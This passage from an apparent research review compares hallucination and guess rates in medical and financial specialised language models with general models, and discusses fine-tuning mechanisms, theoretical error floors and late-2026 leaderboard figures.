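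The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the labels "general" and "medical" were unrelated to the scores. With groups of seven and four models, an exact rank test gives 0.012 when the general model scores higher in 27 of the 28 pairings, so the two groups' scores probably overlapped very little. Anyone choosing among these eleven models would almost certainly have done better with a general one.

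The result can't show that medical training caused the gap, because the groups differ in other ways. The general group includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed frontier model from 2025 whose size Google has not published. The medical group includes MedGemma, an open model from the same year with versions of 4 and 27 billion parameters. Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which were in the first version of the study, were also older than their general competitors. If the four medical models were also the four smallest, a test of small against large models would give the same p-value, because it would compare the same two groups.

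Four models are also too few to represent all medical models. The median of four scores is the average of the middle two, so replacing a single model could move it by many points. Medical models often share a base model and may therefore share its weaknesses.

### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical models with the general models they were built from. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, which isolated the effect of the medical training.

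The models answered 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. A model's score can depend heavily on the prompt's layout, and the best layout differs between models. The team therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and solved examples for each model and kept the one that worked best on separate practice questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see how much each difference in accuracy could vary by chance. A medical model counted as better or worse only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

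With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models were better than their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. Converted into numbers of question sets, the results for each model were:

| Medical model | Base model | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
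| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Two small models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, account for 22 of the 34 losses. The other five together have 11 wins, 12 losses and 40 ties. Medical training therefore made little measurable difference to most of these models, although a tie can also mean that the question set was too small to show a difference. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had probably already been trained on much of the same material, since most of the medical models were trained mainly on PubMed articles, which general training collections often include.

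Many of the medical models' losses came from failing to give a usable answer and had little to do with medical knowledge. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if a model repeated all the options or picked several. When the team limited the models' output to the letter of an option, the share of comparisons in which the medical model was worse fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share in which it was better hardly changed, at 11.2%.

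The study also helps explain why the makers of medical models often report improvements. In tests without solved examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the fair procedure. When the team chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored whether differences could be due to chance, they won 70.5%.

#### Patient records

Exam results may not predict how well a model handles patient records. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten medical models and to questions about clinical notes, such as what an abbreviation means or whether a patient has diabetes. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and worse in 56.7%. There were only 30 comparisons, because most of the notes were too long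 to fit into the prompt with the examples.

Without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 28% of the comparisons and lost 36%. But two of them, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical Camel, beat their base model on 75% and 87.5% of the question sets respectively, and lost on none. Both were built on the plain version of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and both had learned partly from conversations and questions with answers. Their lead may therefore come from this practice in answering rather than from the medical content. Clinical Camel's results support that explanation. When the prompt included three solved examples, which show any model what kind of answer to give, it won none of its three comparisons and lost two. But Med42 still won two and lost none.

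#### Which general model counts as the base

Even a small difference between versions of the base model can reverse a result. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) gave models 347 case questions from the New England Journal of Medicine. BioMistral-7B, the most successful medical model in the table above, got 37.2% right, while Mistral-7B-Instruct got 46.4%. But the Mistral model they tested was version 0.2, and BioMistral was built from version 0.1.

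OpenBioLLM-8B did much worse in the same test, scoring 30.0% against 64.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. According to Jeong and colleagues, it was built on the plain Llama 3 8B, which lacks Meta's training to follow instructions. It tied with that model on 8 of 13 question sets. The studies used different questions, but much of the 34-point gap probably reflects the missing instruction training rather than harm from the medical text. The larger OpenBioLLM-70B was built on the instruction-trained version, and the two scored almost the same (74.1% and 74.6%).

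These studies measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is not quite the same as measuring hallucination. A model that must choose an option can't abstain, and it doesn't have to write an explanation, where many false statements occur. The results are evidence against the idea that medical training reliably adds knowledge, but finding out whether it makes models less cautious requires a different kind of test.

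### Misleading questions about medical images

People sometimes upload the wrong picture or ask about a finding that isn't there. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how models that accept images respond to such mistakes. They used multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with an option to reject the question. One task replaced the X-ray with an unrelated picture, such as a retina or an X-ray of another body part. Another asked about a feature that the X-ray didn't show. They also had the models write reports on 200 X-rays and counted the diseases each report mentioned that were not in the image.

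| Model | Type | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Wrong images noticed | False premises noticed | Share of reported diseases not in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | General, closed | 24.4% | 97.8% | 35.6% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA 13B | General, open | 34.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 76.0% |
| MiniGPT 7B | General, open | 32.6% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Medical | 21.6% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 73.7% |
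| XrayGPT 7B | Chest X-rays | 28.6% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 57.6% |
| LLM-CXR 3B | Chest X-rays | 22.0% | 10.4% | 4.6% | 57.0% |
| CheXagent 8B | Chest X-rays | 41.0% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 46.1% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that medical models hallucinate more than general ones despite doing better on standard tasks. The comparison between CheXagent and GPT-4V fits this conclusion well, since CheXagent had more knowledge of X-rays but accepted most of the unrelated pictures.

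However, GPT-4V was the only general model that resisted the misleading inputs. The two open general models detected fewer wrong images than any of the medical models, even though LLaVA was larger than every medical model. When the models wrote reports from inputs that were not misleading, all three chest X-ray models invented a smaller share of diseases than GPT-4V did. On this evidence, training on X-rays reduced invention in ordinary work, and all the small open models handled misleading questions poorly.

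The models' bias toward certain options also affected the scores. When the team reworded the rejection option from "This is not a suitable question for the image" to "None of the above", LLaVA's score rose notably and GPT-4V's fell. CheXagent tended to reject any answer the prompt suggested, including 96.4% of the wrong suggestions and 76.8% of the right ones.

#### Models of equal size

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) compares medical and general models of equal size. Its 1,000 questions cover CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and microscope images of tissue. A quarter are ordinary. The rest come with the wrong type of image, contain a false premise, or openly suggest a false answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

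| Model | Type | Ordinary | Wrong image type | False premise | False suggestion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
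| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |

The general model led by 37 points at 4 billion parameters and by 33 points at 7 billion. Its lead was much larger on questions with a false premise than on ordinary ones. Cao and Peng warn of an "illusion of progress", in which medical training adds knowledge but weakens resistance to misleading questions.

The models in these comparisons are the same size, but they differ in more than medical training. MedGemma is built on Google's Gemma 3, not Qwen3-VL, so the 37-point gap includes every difference between Google's and Alibaba's general training. Such differences can be large even between generations of one model family. The older Qwen2-VL-7B, also a general model, noticed only 20% of the false premises, although it is bigger than Qwen3-VL-4B. LLaVA-Med likewise started from a version of LLaVA earlier than 1.5. When Jeong and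 colleagues compared LLaVA-Med with its actual base model on eight sets of ordinary questions about medical images, it was better on one, tied on five and worse on two.

Size made a large difference between the two MedGemma models. They scored the same on ordinary questions, but the larger one flagged 70.0% of the false premises and the smaller one 2.4%. So medical training doesn't prevent a model from flagging false premises, at least at 27 billion parameters. Testing Gemma 3 on the same questions would show whether the training weakened the smaller model.

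### Specialised models that improved on their base models

Some specialised models do make fewer mistakes than the models they were built from. DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so in a test by He, Gu and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, 2026). They planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. Some errors needed only general knowledge to spot, such as the date 30 February. Others involved financial terms or rules, or required reasoning across the document, as when the text gives growth as 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%. A model had to find the sentence with the error and name the type of error. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

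| Model | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 14.67 | 8.33 | 3.79 | 9.85 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 18.72 | 17.19 | 8.66 | 15.81 |
| Fin-R1 | 5.63 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning first | 24.93 | 18.06 | 8.60 | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning first | 47.60 | 38.60 | 27.96 | 39.99 |
| GPT-4o | 52.33 | 47.36 | 38.00 | 48.34 |

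Two makers gave the same general model financial training and got opposite results. DianJin-R1 scored twice as high as the base model on errors of financial knowledge and financial reasoning and improved less on general errors, as one would expect if the financial training helped. Fin-R1, which came first on single company filings in the Fin-RATE test, scored a third as high as the base model.

The test measures how well a model finds errors in text it is given, not how often it makes its own. It also requires the model to label the exact type of error, so a model that can't follow the instructions scores badly even if it detects an error. GPT-4o, which scored highest, may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the errors.

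#### Newer medical models for images

Newer medical models that interpret images also do better. *MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of models on 1,128 misleading and 1,110 sound questions about medical images. The models gave free-text answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer's clinical accuracy from 1 to 10. On the misleading questions, the 14 medical models averaged 4.41, the 12 open general models 4.36, and five closed general models 5.43.

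The medical average doesn't show the difference between older and newer models. The early Med-Flamingo scored 3.01, and MedGemma-4B scored 3.75. Chiron-o1, Lingshu-7B, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and LLaVA-Med version 1.5 all scored between 5.03 and 5.09, slightly above the best open general model at 4.99. Lingshu's result is the most useful because its makers built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also in the test. Lingshu scored 5.06 on the misleading questions, compared with 4.28 for its base model, and 6.62 on the sound ones, compared with 6.12.

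LLaVA-Med came last in Cao and Peng's multiple-choice test but did well in Yan and colleagues' test, where it answered in its own words. It may write better answers than its multiple-choice scores suggest. Another possible explanation is that Yan and colleagues took their images from the training collections of LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, so both models may already have been trained on some of the test images.

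#### Training aimed at hallucination

Developers can also train a model on the kind of question that makes it hallucinate. MedHallTune, a collection of about a million questions and answers on some 100,000 images, is mainly meant for this. Roughly half the questions have a false premise, which the answer corrects. For example, a user asks whether the yellowish fluid around a wound is pus, and the correct answer is that the image shows no such fluid. The other half are sound questions, included so that the model doesn't learn to object to everything.

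Yan and colleagues trained five models on this material and compared each with its earlier self:

| Model | Misleading questions, before → after | Sound questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 7B (medical) | 5.03 → 5.92 | 6.28 → 6.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.28 → 5.29 | 6.12 → 6.17 |
| InternVL 1.5 4B | 4.25 → 5.01 | 6.02 → 6.61 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.21 → 4.68 | 5.95 → 6.56 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 4.82 → 4.97 | 6.03 → 6.49 |

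All five models improved on both kinds of question, so they did not simply learn to say no. LLaVA-Med scored higher on the misleading questions than OpenAI's o3, the best closed model, at 5.77. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and reference answers and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. Medical students and physicians checked the test questions, which makes errors in them less likely.

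Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, trained models to recognise false medical statements. They turned five existing collections of exam questions, clinical notes and research summaries into more than 800,000 statements, some with a source text, and labelled each true or false. Two doctoral students in medical fields checked a sample and on average accepted 91% of the labels. They scored the models by averaging the F1 for false statements and the F1 for true ones.

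| Model | Type | Before | After training on MedHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | General | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MedLlama3-8B | Medical | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Medical | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | General | 0.87 | not trained |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 0.66 | not trained |

All three medical models come from the Llama 3 family, and before the targeted training each scored lower than the general Llama model of the same size. Ordinary medical training had not made them better at recognising false medical statements, and it had apparently made OpenBioLLM much worse. The targeted training raised the score of every model that received it.

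The results were weaker on three smaller sets in which people had labelled or planted the errors. The trained Llama 3 8B improved clearly on two, from 0.91 to 0.98 and from 0.50 to 0.63, but not on the third. OpenBioLLM-8B improved from 0.79 to 0.90 on one set and fell from 0.54 to 0.27 on another. MedLlama3-8B did not improve on any. But before the training, MedLlama3-8B had matched or beaten Llama 3 8B on two of the three sets and come within 0.01 on the other. The medical models' disadvantage on the main test may therefore partly reflect how Lamarche and colleagues built that test.

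### How further training could cause hallucination

The effects of training on medical or financial text vary, so it is useful to ask which features of the training do harm. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms but have tested only some of them directly.

#### Learning to state facts the base model did not know

Suppose a base model hasn't learned the dose of a rare drug, and a developer fine-tunes it to answer "15 mg" when asked. Since nothing the model learned earlier leads to that answer, it may learn both the fact and a more general habit of giving a precise figure whenever someone asks for a dose. It could then produce a made-up figure when asked about another rare drug.

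In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects its accuracy. They first checked which facts a general model from Google could already answer questions about, then fine-tuned copies of it on question sets with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before, and the increase was proportional to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase.

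The experiment supports the mechanism, but it used general facts, such as those about people and places. Its relevance to medicine depends on how many of the training facts are new to the base model. PubMed articles may add few new facts, if Jeong and colleagues are right that most of the articles were already in the base models' training data. The risk seems greater when a much larger model writes the training answers, because those can contain many facts that the small model never learned. A developer could check this by testing the base model on the training questions first.

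#### Losing the habit of abstaining

Developers often train general models to admit when they don't know something. If every example in a later medical training set has a definite answer, the model only practises answering, and it may lose the habit of admitting ignorance even if all the answers are correct. Meditron, for example, could not have lost the habit this way, because its developers started from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to admit ignorance.

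Dorfner and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built from. One of their tests uses long fictional patient records, and part of it checks whether a model notices that a record doesn't contain the requested information. OpenBioLLM-70B did worse than its base model on every part of the test, especially this one. But another medical model, JSL-MedMNX-7B, did better on this part than the Mistral model it came from and worse on the others. In the MedHallu test, the medical model UltraMedical also chose "not sure" far more often than its general counterpart.

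The habit therefore seems to depend on what the training examples contain, not on whether they are medical. The MedHallTune results fit this, because all five models got better at contradicting the user after training on examples where that was the right response. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on the same medical material, one with examples of abstaining and one without, but none of these studies did this.

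#### Filling gaps from familiar patterns

Financial reports often attribute rising revenue to higher demand, and patient records often list fever and cough with pneumonia. A model trained on thousands of such documents gets better at predicting what usually comes next. When a detail is missing or hard to find, the model may therefore supply the usual one, even though the document doesn't contain it. Fin-RATE offers this explanation for the finance models' invented figures. Gu and colleagues likewise expected medical models to mention diseases that often occur together, and to do so more often in longer texts.

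Neither study tested this explanation. The X-ray reports provide some evidence against it, because the models with the most training on such reports invented the smallest share of diseases. A proper test would use documents that break the usual pattern, such as a report from a company whose revenue fell despite higher demand. If specialised models gave the usual pattern instead of what the document said more often than their base models did, that would be solid evidence for the explanation.

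#### Forgetting general skills

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's general abilities, such as following instructions, reading long texts and checking whether a question makes sense. Training on medical text alone optimises the model for that text without penalising damage to other abilities, so those abilities can deteriorate, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

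The clearest example is OpenBioLLM-70B, which scored almost the same as its base model on the journal's case questions, so it had lost little knowledge. But when Dorfner and colleagues asked for a list of a patient's current problems, its F1 for naming the right medical concepts was 17.7%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. It also did worse at assigning diagnosis codes. The many unusable answers in the multiple-choice tests by Jeong and colleagues also suggest lost skills, although some of those models were built on plain base models that were never good at following instructions.

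Forgetting can lead to hallucination because noticing a wrong image or a missing document is largely a general skill. Gu and colleagues tried to supply this skill by having a general model break a misleading question into simpler ones, pass these to CheXagent or LLM-CXR, and combine the answers. These pairs did better than the best single model, which suggests that the X-ray models had useful knowledge but couldn't judge when it applied.

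Dorfner and colleagues offer forgetting as a hypothesis, with mixed support. They point out that models with only instruction fine-tuning lost less than others, but OpenBioLLM-8B, which they include in that group, had one of the largest shortfalls. They also didn't train any models themselves. A developer could test the hypothesis by mixing general material into the medical training and seeing whether the lost skills return.

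#### Inheriting the base model's limits

A specialised model can also hallucinate more than current general models even if it lost no ability in training, because its base model is often older. DianJin-R1 scored 6 points more than its base model at finding errors in financial documents, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 30 points more. Most of that difference came from reasoning before answering. Without this reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored only slightly higher than DianJin-R1.

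He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines the highest score a specialised model can reach. They compared two finance models with newer general ones, but did not test several base models with the same financial training. Lamarche and colleagues came closer to such a test by training both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on MedHal, and their results suggest that the base model constrains the score less than that. After this training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.90 on false medical statements, above the untrained Llama 3 70B at 0.87 and the newer Qwen3-8B at 0.76. Qwen3-8B reached 0.89 with the same training, so its initial lead over Llama 3 8B disappeared. A small, older model can evidently overcome its base model's limits on a narrow task when it is trained on examples of that task. Training on general medical text did not do this for OpenBioLLM, whose 70-billion-parameter version scored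 lower than the untrained Llama 3 8B.

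## Why smaller and open models fall further behind on rare knowledge

Targeted training can teach a small model to recognise false medical statements, but it can't easily supply the many doses, rare diseases and company figures that only a larger model learned in pretraining. This missing knowledge leads to a false answer only when the model guesses, and a short formula separates missing knowledge from guessing.

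Say a test has N questions, and a model answers c of them correctly and i wrongly. Let k be the share it answers correctly, c / N. Its guess rate, g, is the share of the other questions that it answers wrongly, i / (N − c). Then

share of wrong answers = i / N = (N − c) / N × i / (N − c) = (1 − k) × g

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for every model. Here is an invented example, in which a large model has a guess rate of 0.3 and a small one 0.7:

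| Questions | Large model, k | Large model, wrong answers | Small model, k | Small model, wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.7 = 7% | 5.5 points |
| Specialist | 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.3 = 6% | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.7 = 35% | 29 points |

The gap in wrong answers between the small and large models grows fivefold on the specialist questions, although neither model guesses more readily there. The small model's rate of wrong answers on these questions would be 15% if it guessed as rarely as the large model when it lacked the answer, and 14% if it lacked the answer no more often than the large model. Either change alone would remove most of the gap, because missing knowledge and readiness to guess multiply each other's effect.

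The gap would grow even if both models lost the same amount of knowledge. If the small model's k fell by only 15 points, as the large one's does, it would give 17.5% wrong answers on specialist questions, and the gap would still double to 11.5 points. The ratio changes only modestly in the original example, where the small model gives 4.7 times as many wrong answers as the large one on common questions and 5.8 times as many on specialist ones.

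The gap can shrink again on the most obscure questions. Suppose the large model's k is 0.10 on these questions and the small one's is 0.02, and both models have a guess rate of 0.5. The gap is then 2.5 points on common questions, 15 on specialist ones and 4 on the most obscure, where neither model knows much. Size therefore matters most for facts that a large model has learned and a small one hasn't.

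The example also assumes that a model guesses equally often on every kind of question it can't answer. A real model may abstain more often when a disease's name is unfamiliar, which would narrow the gap.

### What determines how much a model knows

The best evidence on rare facts comes from older models whose training text is public. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents related to each of a large set of quiz questions. For the question of where Dante was born, their software counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

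Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, the reverse of the models' pattern, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. Performance on rare questions changed little, because the first model had answered few of them correctly either.

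Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the BLOOM models grew tenfold. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had.

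That forecast now looks too pessimistic. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions meant for experts, was 39% in November 2025. Within a year, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The questions differ from those Kandpal and colleagues used, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. But no company made its models a million times larger in a year, and better data and training methods probably account for much of the rise.

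Small models also lag on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was right over four times as often as the smallest, a 560-million-parameter model. A model that small already misses much common knowledge, so the gap has less room to grow on rarer facts.

Li and colleagues tested whether rarity also leads to more false statements. They took the 5,000 people, places and things that Wikipedia mentions most often, sorted them into ten groups by frequency, and had ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B introduce 1,000 of them. Both models hallucinated least about the most frequent group, which accounts for over 85% of the mentions, and the rates rose in three steps across the groups. But even the least frequent group is mentioned often on Wikipedia, so the test is weak evidence about rare diseases or small listed companies. GPT-4 checked the introductions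 and may have missed more errors in those about less familiar subjects.

More training doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination in every field. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of Baichuan 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved between 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of training. Its scores on general tests improved with training, but its hallucination rate fluctuated, falling overall in biomedicine but not in finance.

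### Size does not predict guessing

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly increased with parameter count among the open models in AA-Omniscience. They left out closed models, whose makers rarely publish sizes. But the guess rate did not reliably fall as models got larger. When wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, scored higher than some larger models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on tests of general ability but guessed often.

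MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest guess rate, 1%, on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard that predates Gemini 4. A model that small can know few of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions. It would rarely mislead or help anyone.

So a small model doesn't necessarily give more false answers than a large one. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku but, by the formula, also gave more than twice as many wrong answers (49% against 22%).

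### Facts that appear only once in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a model that has only been pretrained makes some false statements even if its training text contains none. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

Their main example is birthdays. The training text gives Einstein's birthday many times but may give another person's only once, in an obituary. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, roughly 20% of birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

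A model can't infer the date from a person's name. But pretraining rewards it for imitating text that usually includes a date, so it generates one too, and that date is almost always wrong.

The formal result covers a set of N training examples, each a question with an answer or an admission of ignorance. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The error rate is the share of all the model's responses that are wrong, the same quantity as (1 − k) × g.
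- s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N.
- w is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies. For birthdays it is 364.
- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It compares how often the model gives responses that it considers likely with how often those responses occur in the training text.

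With s = 0.20, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the floor is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, because the third term is larger. For multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, 2/w is 0.67, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues use a different theorem. They also show that a calibrated model can get close to the floor, with an error rate barely above s when N is large.

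The result assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is one way to write each answer, and that later questions follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The result also assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, which matters more in medicine. Drugs whose names end in "-pril" mostly lower blood pressure in the same way, so a model can often infer what an unfamiliar one does. A small company's quarterly profit, like a person's birthday, is much harder to infer from other facts.

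This work builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which used a narrower idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is a statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version allows any division of statements into valid and wrong ones.

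#### What the floor leaves out

The formula doesn't include model size, so two models trained on the same text have the same lower bound on hallucination. Facts that appear only once in that text therefore can't explain why the smaller model does worse. The difference comes from facts that appear several times, which a small model may not retain even though a large one does.

Kalai and colleagues give a second bound for models that are too limited to represent a pattern or have learned it badly. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, the open model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D.

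The floor also doesn't apply to every finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program isn't calibrated in the required sense, so δ is large. Later training can move a language model in the same direction by teaching it to abstain more often than writers do in its training text.

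### Why models keep guessing after further training

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, abstaining can never score higher than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests also trains it to guess.

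Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, the closed model ChatGPT and the open models DeepSeek and Llama each made one up.

They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. For a required confidence t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

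p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. The AA-Omniscience index deducts 1 point, which corresponds to 50%. The quarter-point penalty in the Med-HALT test corresponds to only 20%.

The incentive is real, but it can't explain the differences between models, because all the large developers face much the same tests. Artificial Analysis has also started to reward caution in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and a low guess rate another 5%. A model that cut its guess rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain almost 3 points out of 100.

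### Guess rates in late 2026

The strongest closed models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this guess rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed this often even though it was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

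The formula turns these figures into shares of wrong answers. It also gives Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's guess rate from their published index scores.

| Model | Date | Accuracy (k) | Guess rate (g) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
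| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

The question set changed in October, so small differences between dates mean little.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 17 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it surely does for drug doses.

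GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but the new model may not have given more wrong answers. If it failed to answer 34% of the questions correctly and the old one failed on 40%, both would have given wrong answers to 20% of the questions.

Developers can change the guess rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so Astra gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google's next large model, Argon, scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

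### What openness itself contributes

Openness itself doesn't change what a model writes, so any gap between open and closed models of the same size and age must come from something else that tends to differ between them.

Size alone may explain a large part of the older gaps. Li and colleagues tested two open model families at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The share of responses with a false statement was 1 to 6 percentage points lower for the larger versions, depending on the field. The closed models led the open ones by 11 points in finance and 24 in biomedicine. If each doubling in size helped as much as this one, it would take about three doublings to close the gap in finance and six in biomedicine. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of those closed models, but three doublings from 13 billion gives only about 100 billion parameters. Six gives over 800 billion, so something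 else probably contributed to the gap in biomedicine.

#### Licensed data

A company that sells access to its model may be able to buy text that other developers can't use, such as paywalled journals or analysts' reports. Publishers may also be less willing to license their text for a model that anyone can download. If a fact appears only once on the public web, a few more documents that state it could be enough for a model to learn it.

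Collecting more public web text is unlikely to help with rare facts as much as adding licensed text could. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large training collections and found that facts rare in one were mostly rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Licensed text could break this pattern because it covers different subjects.

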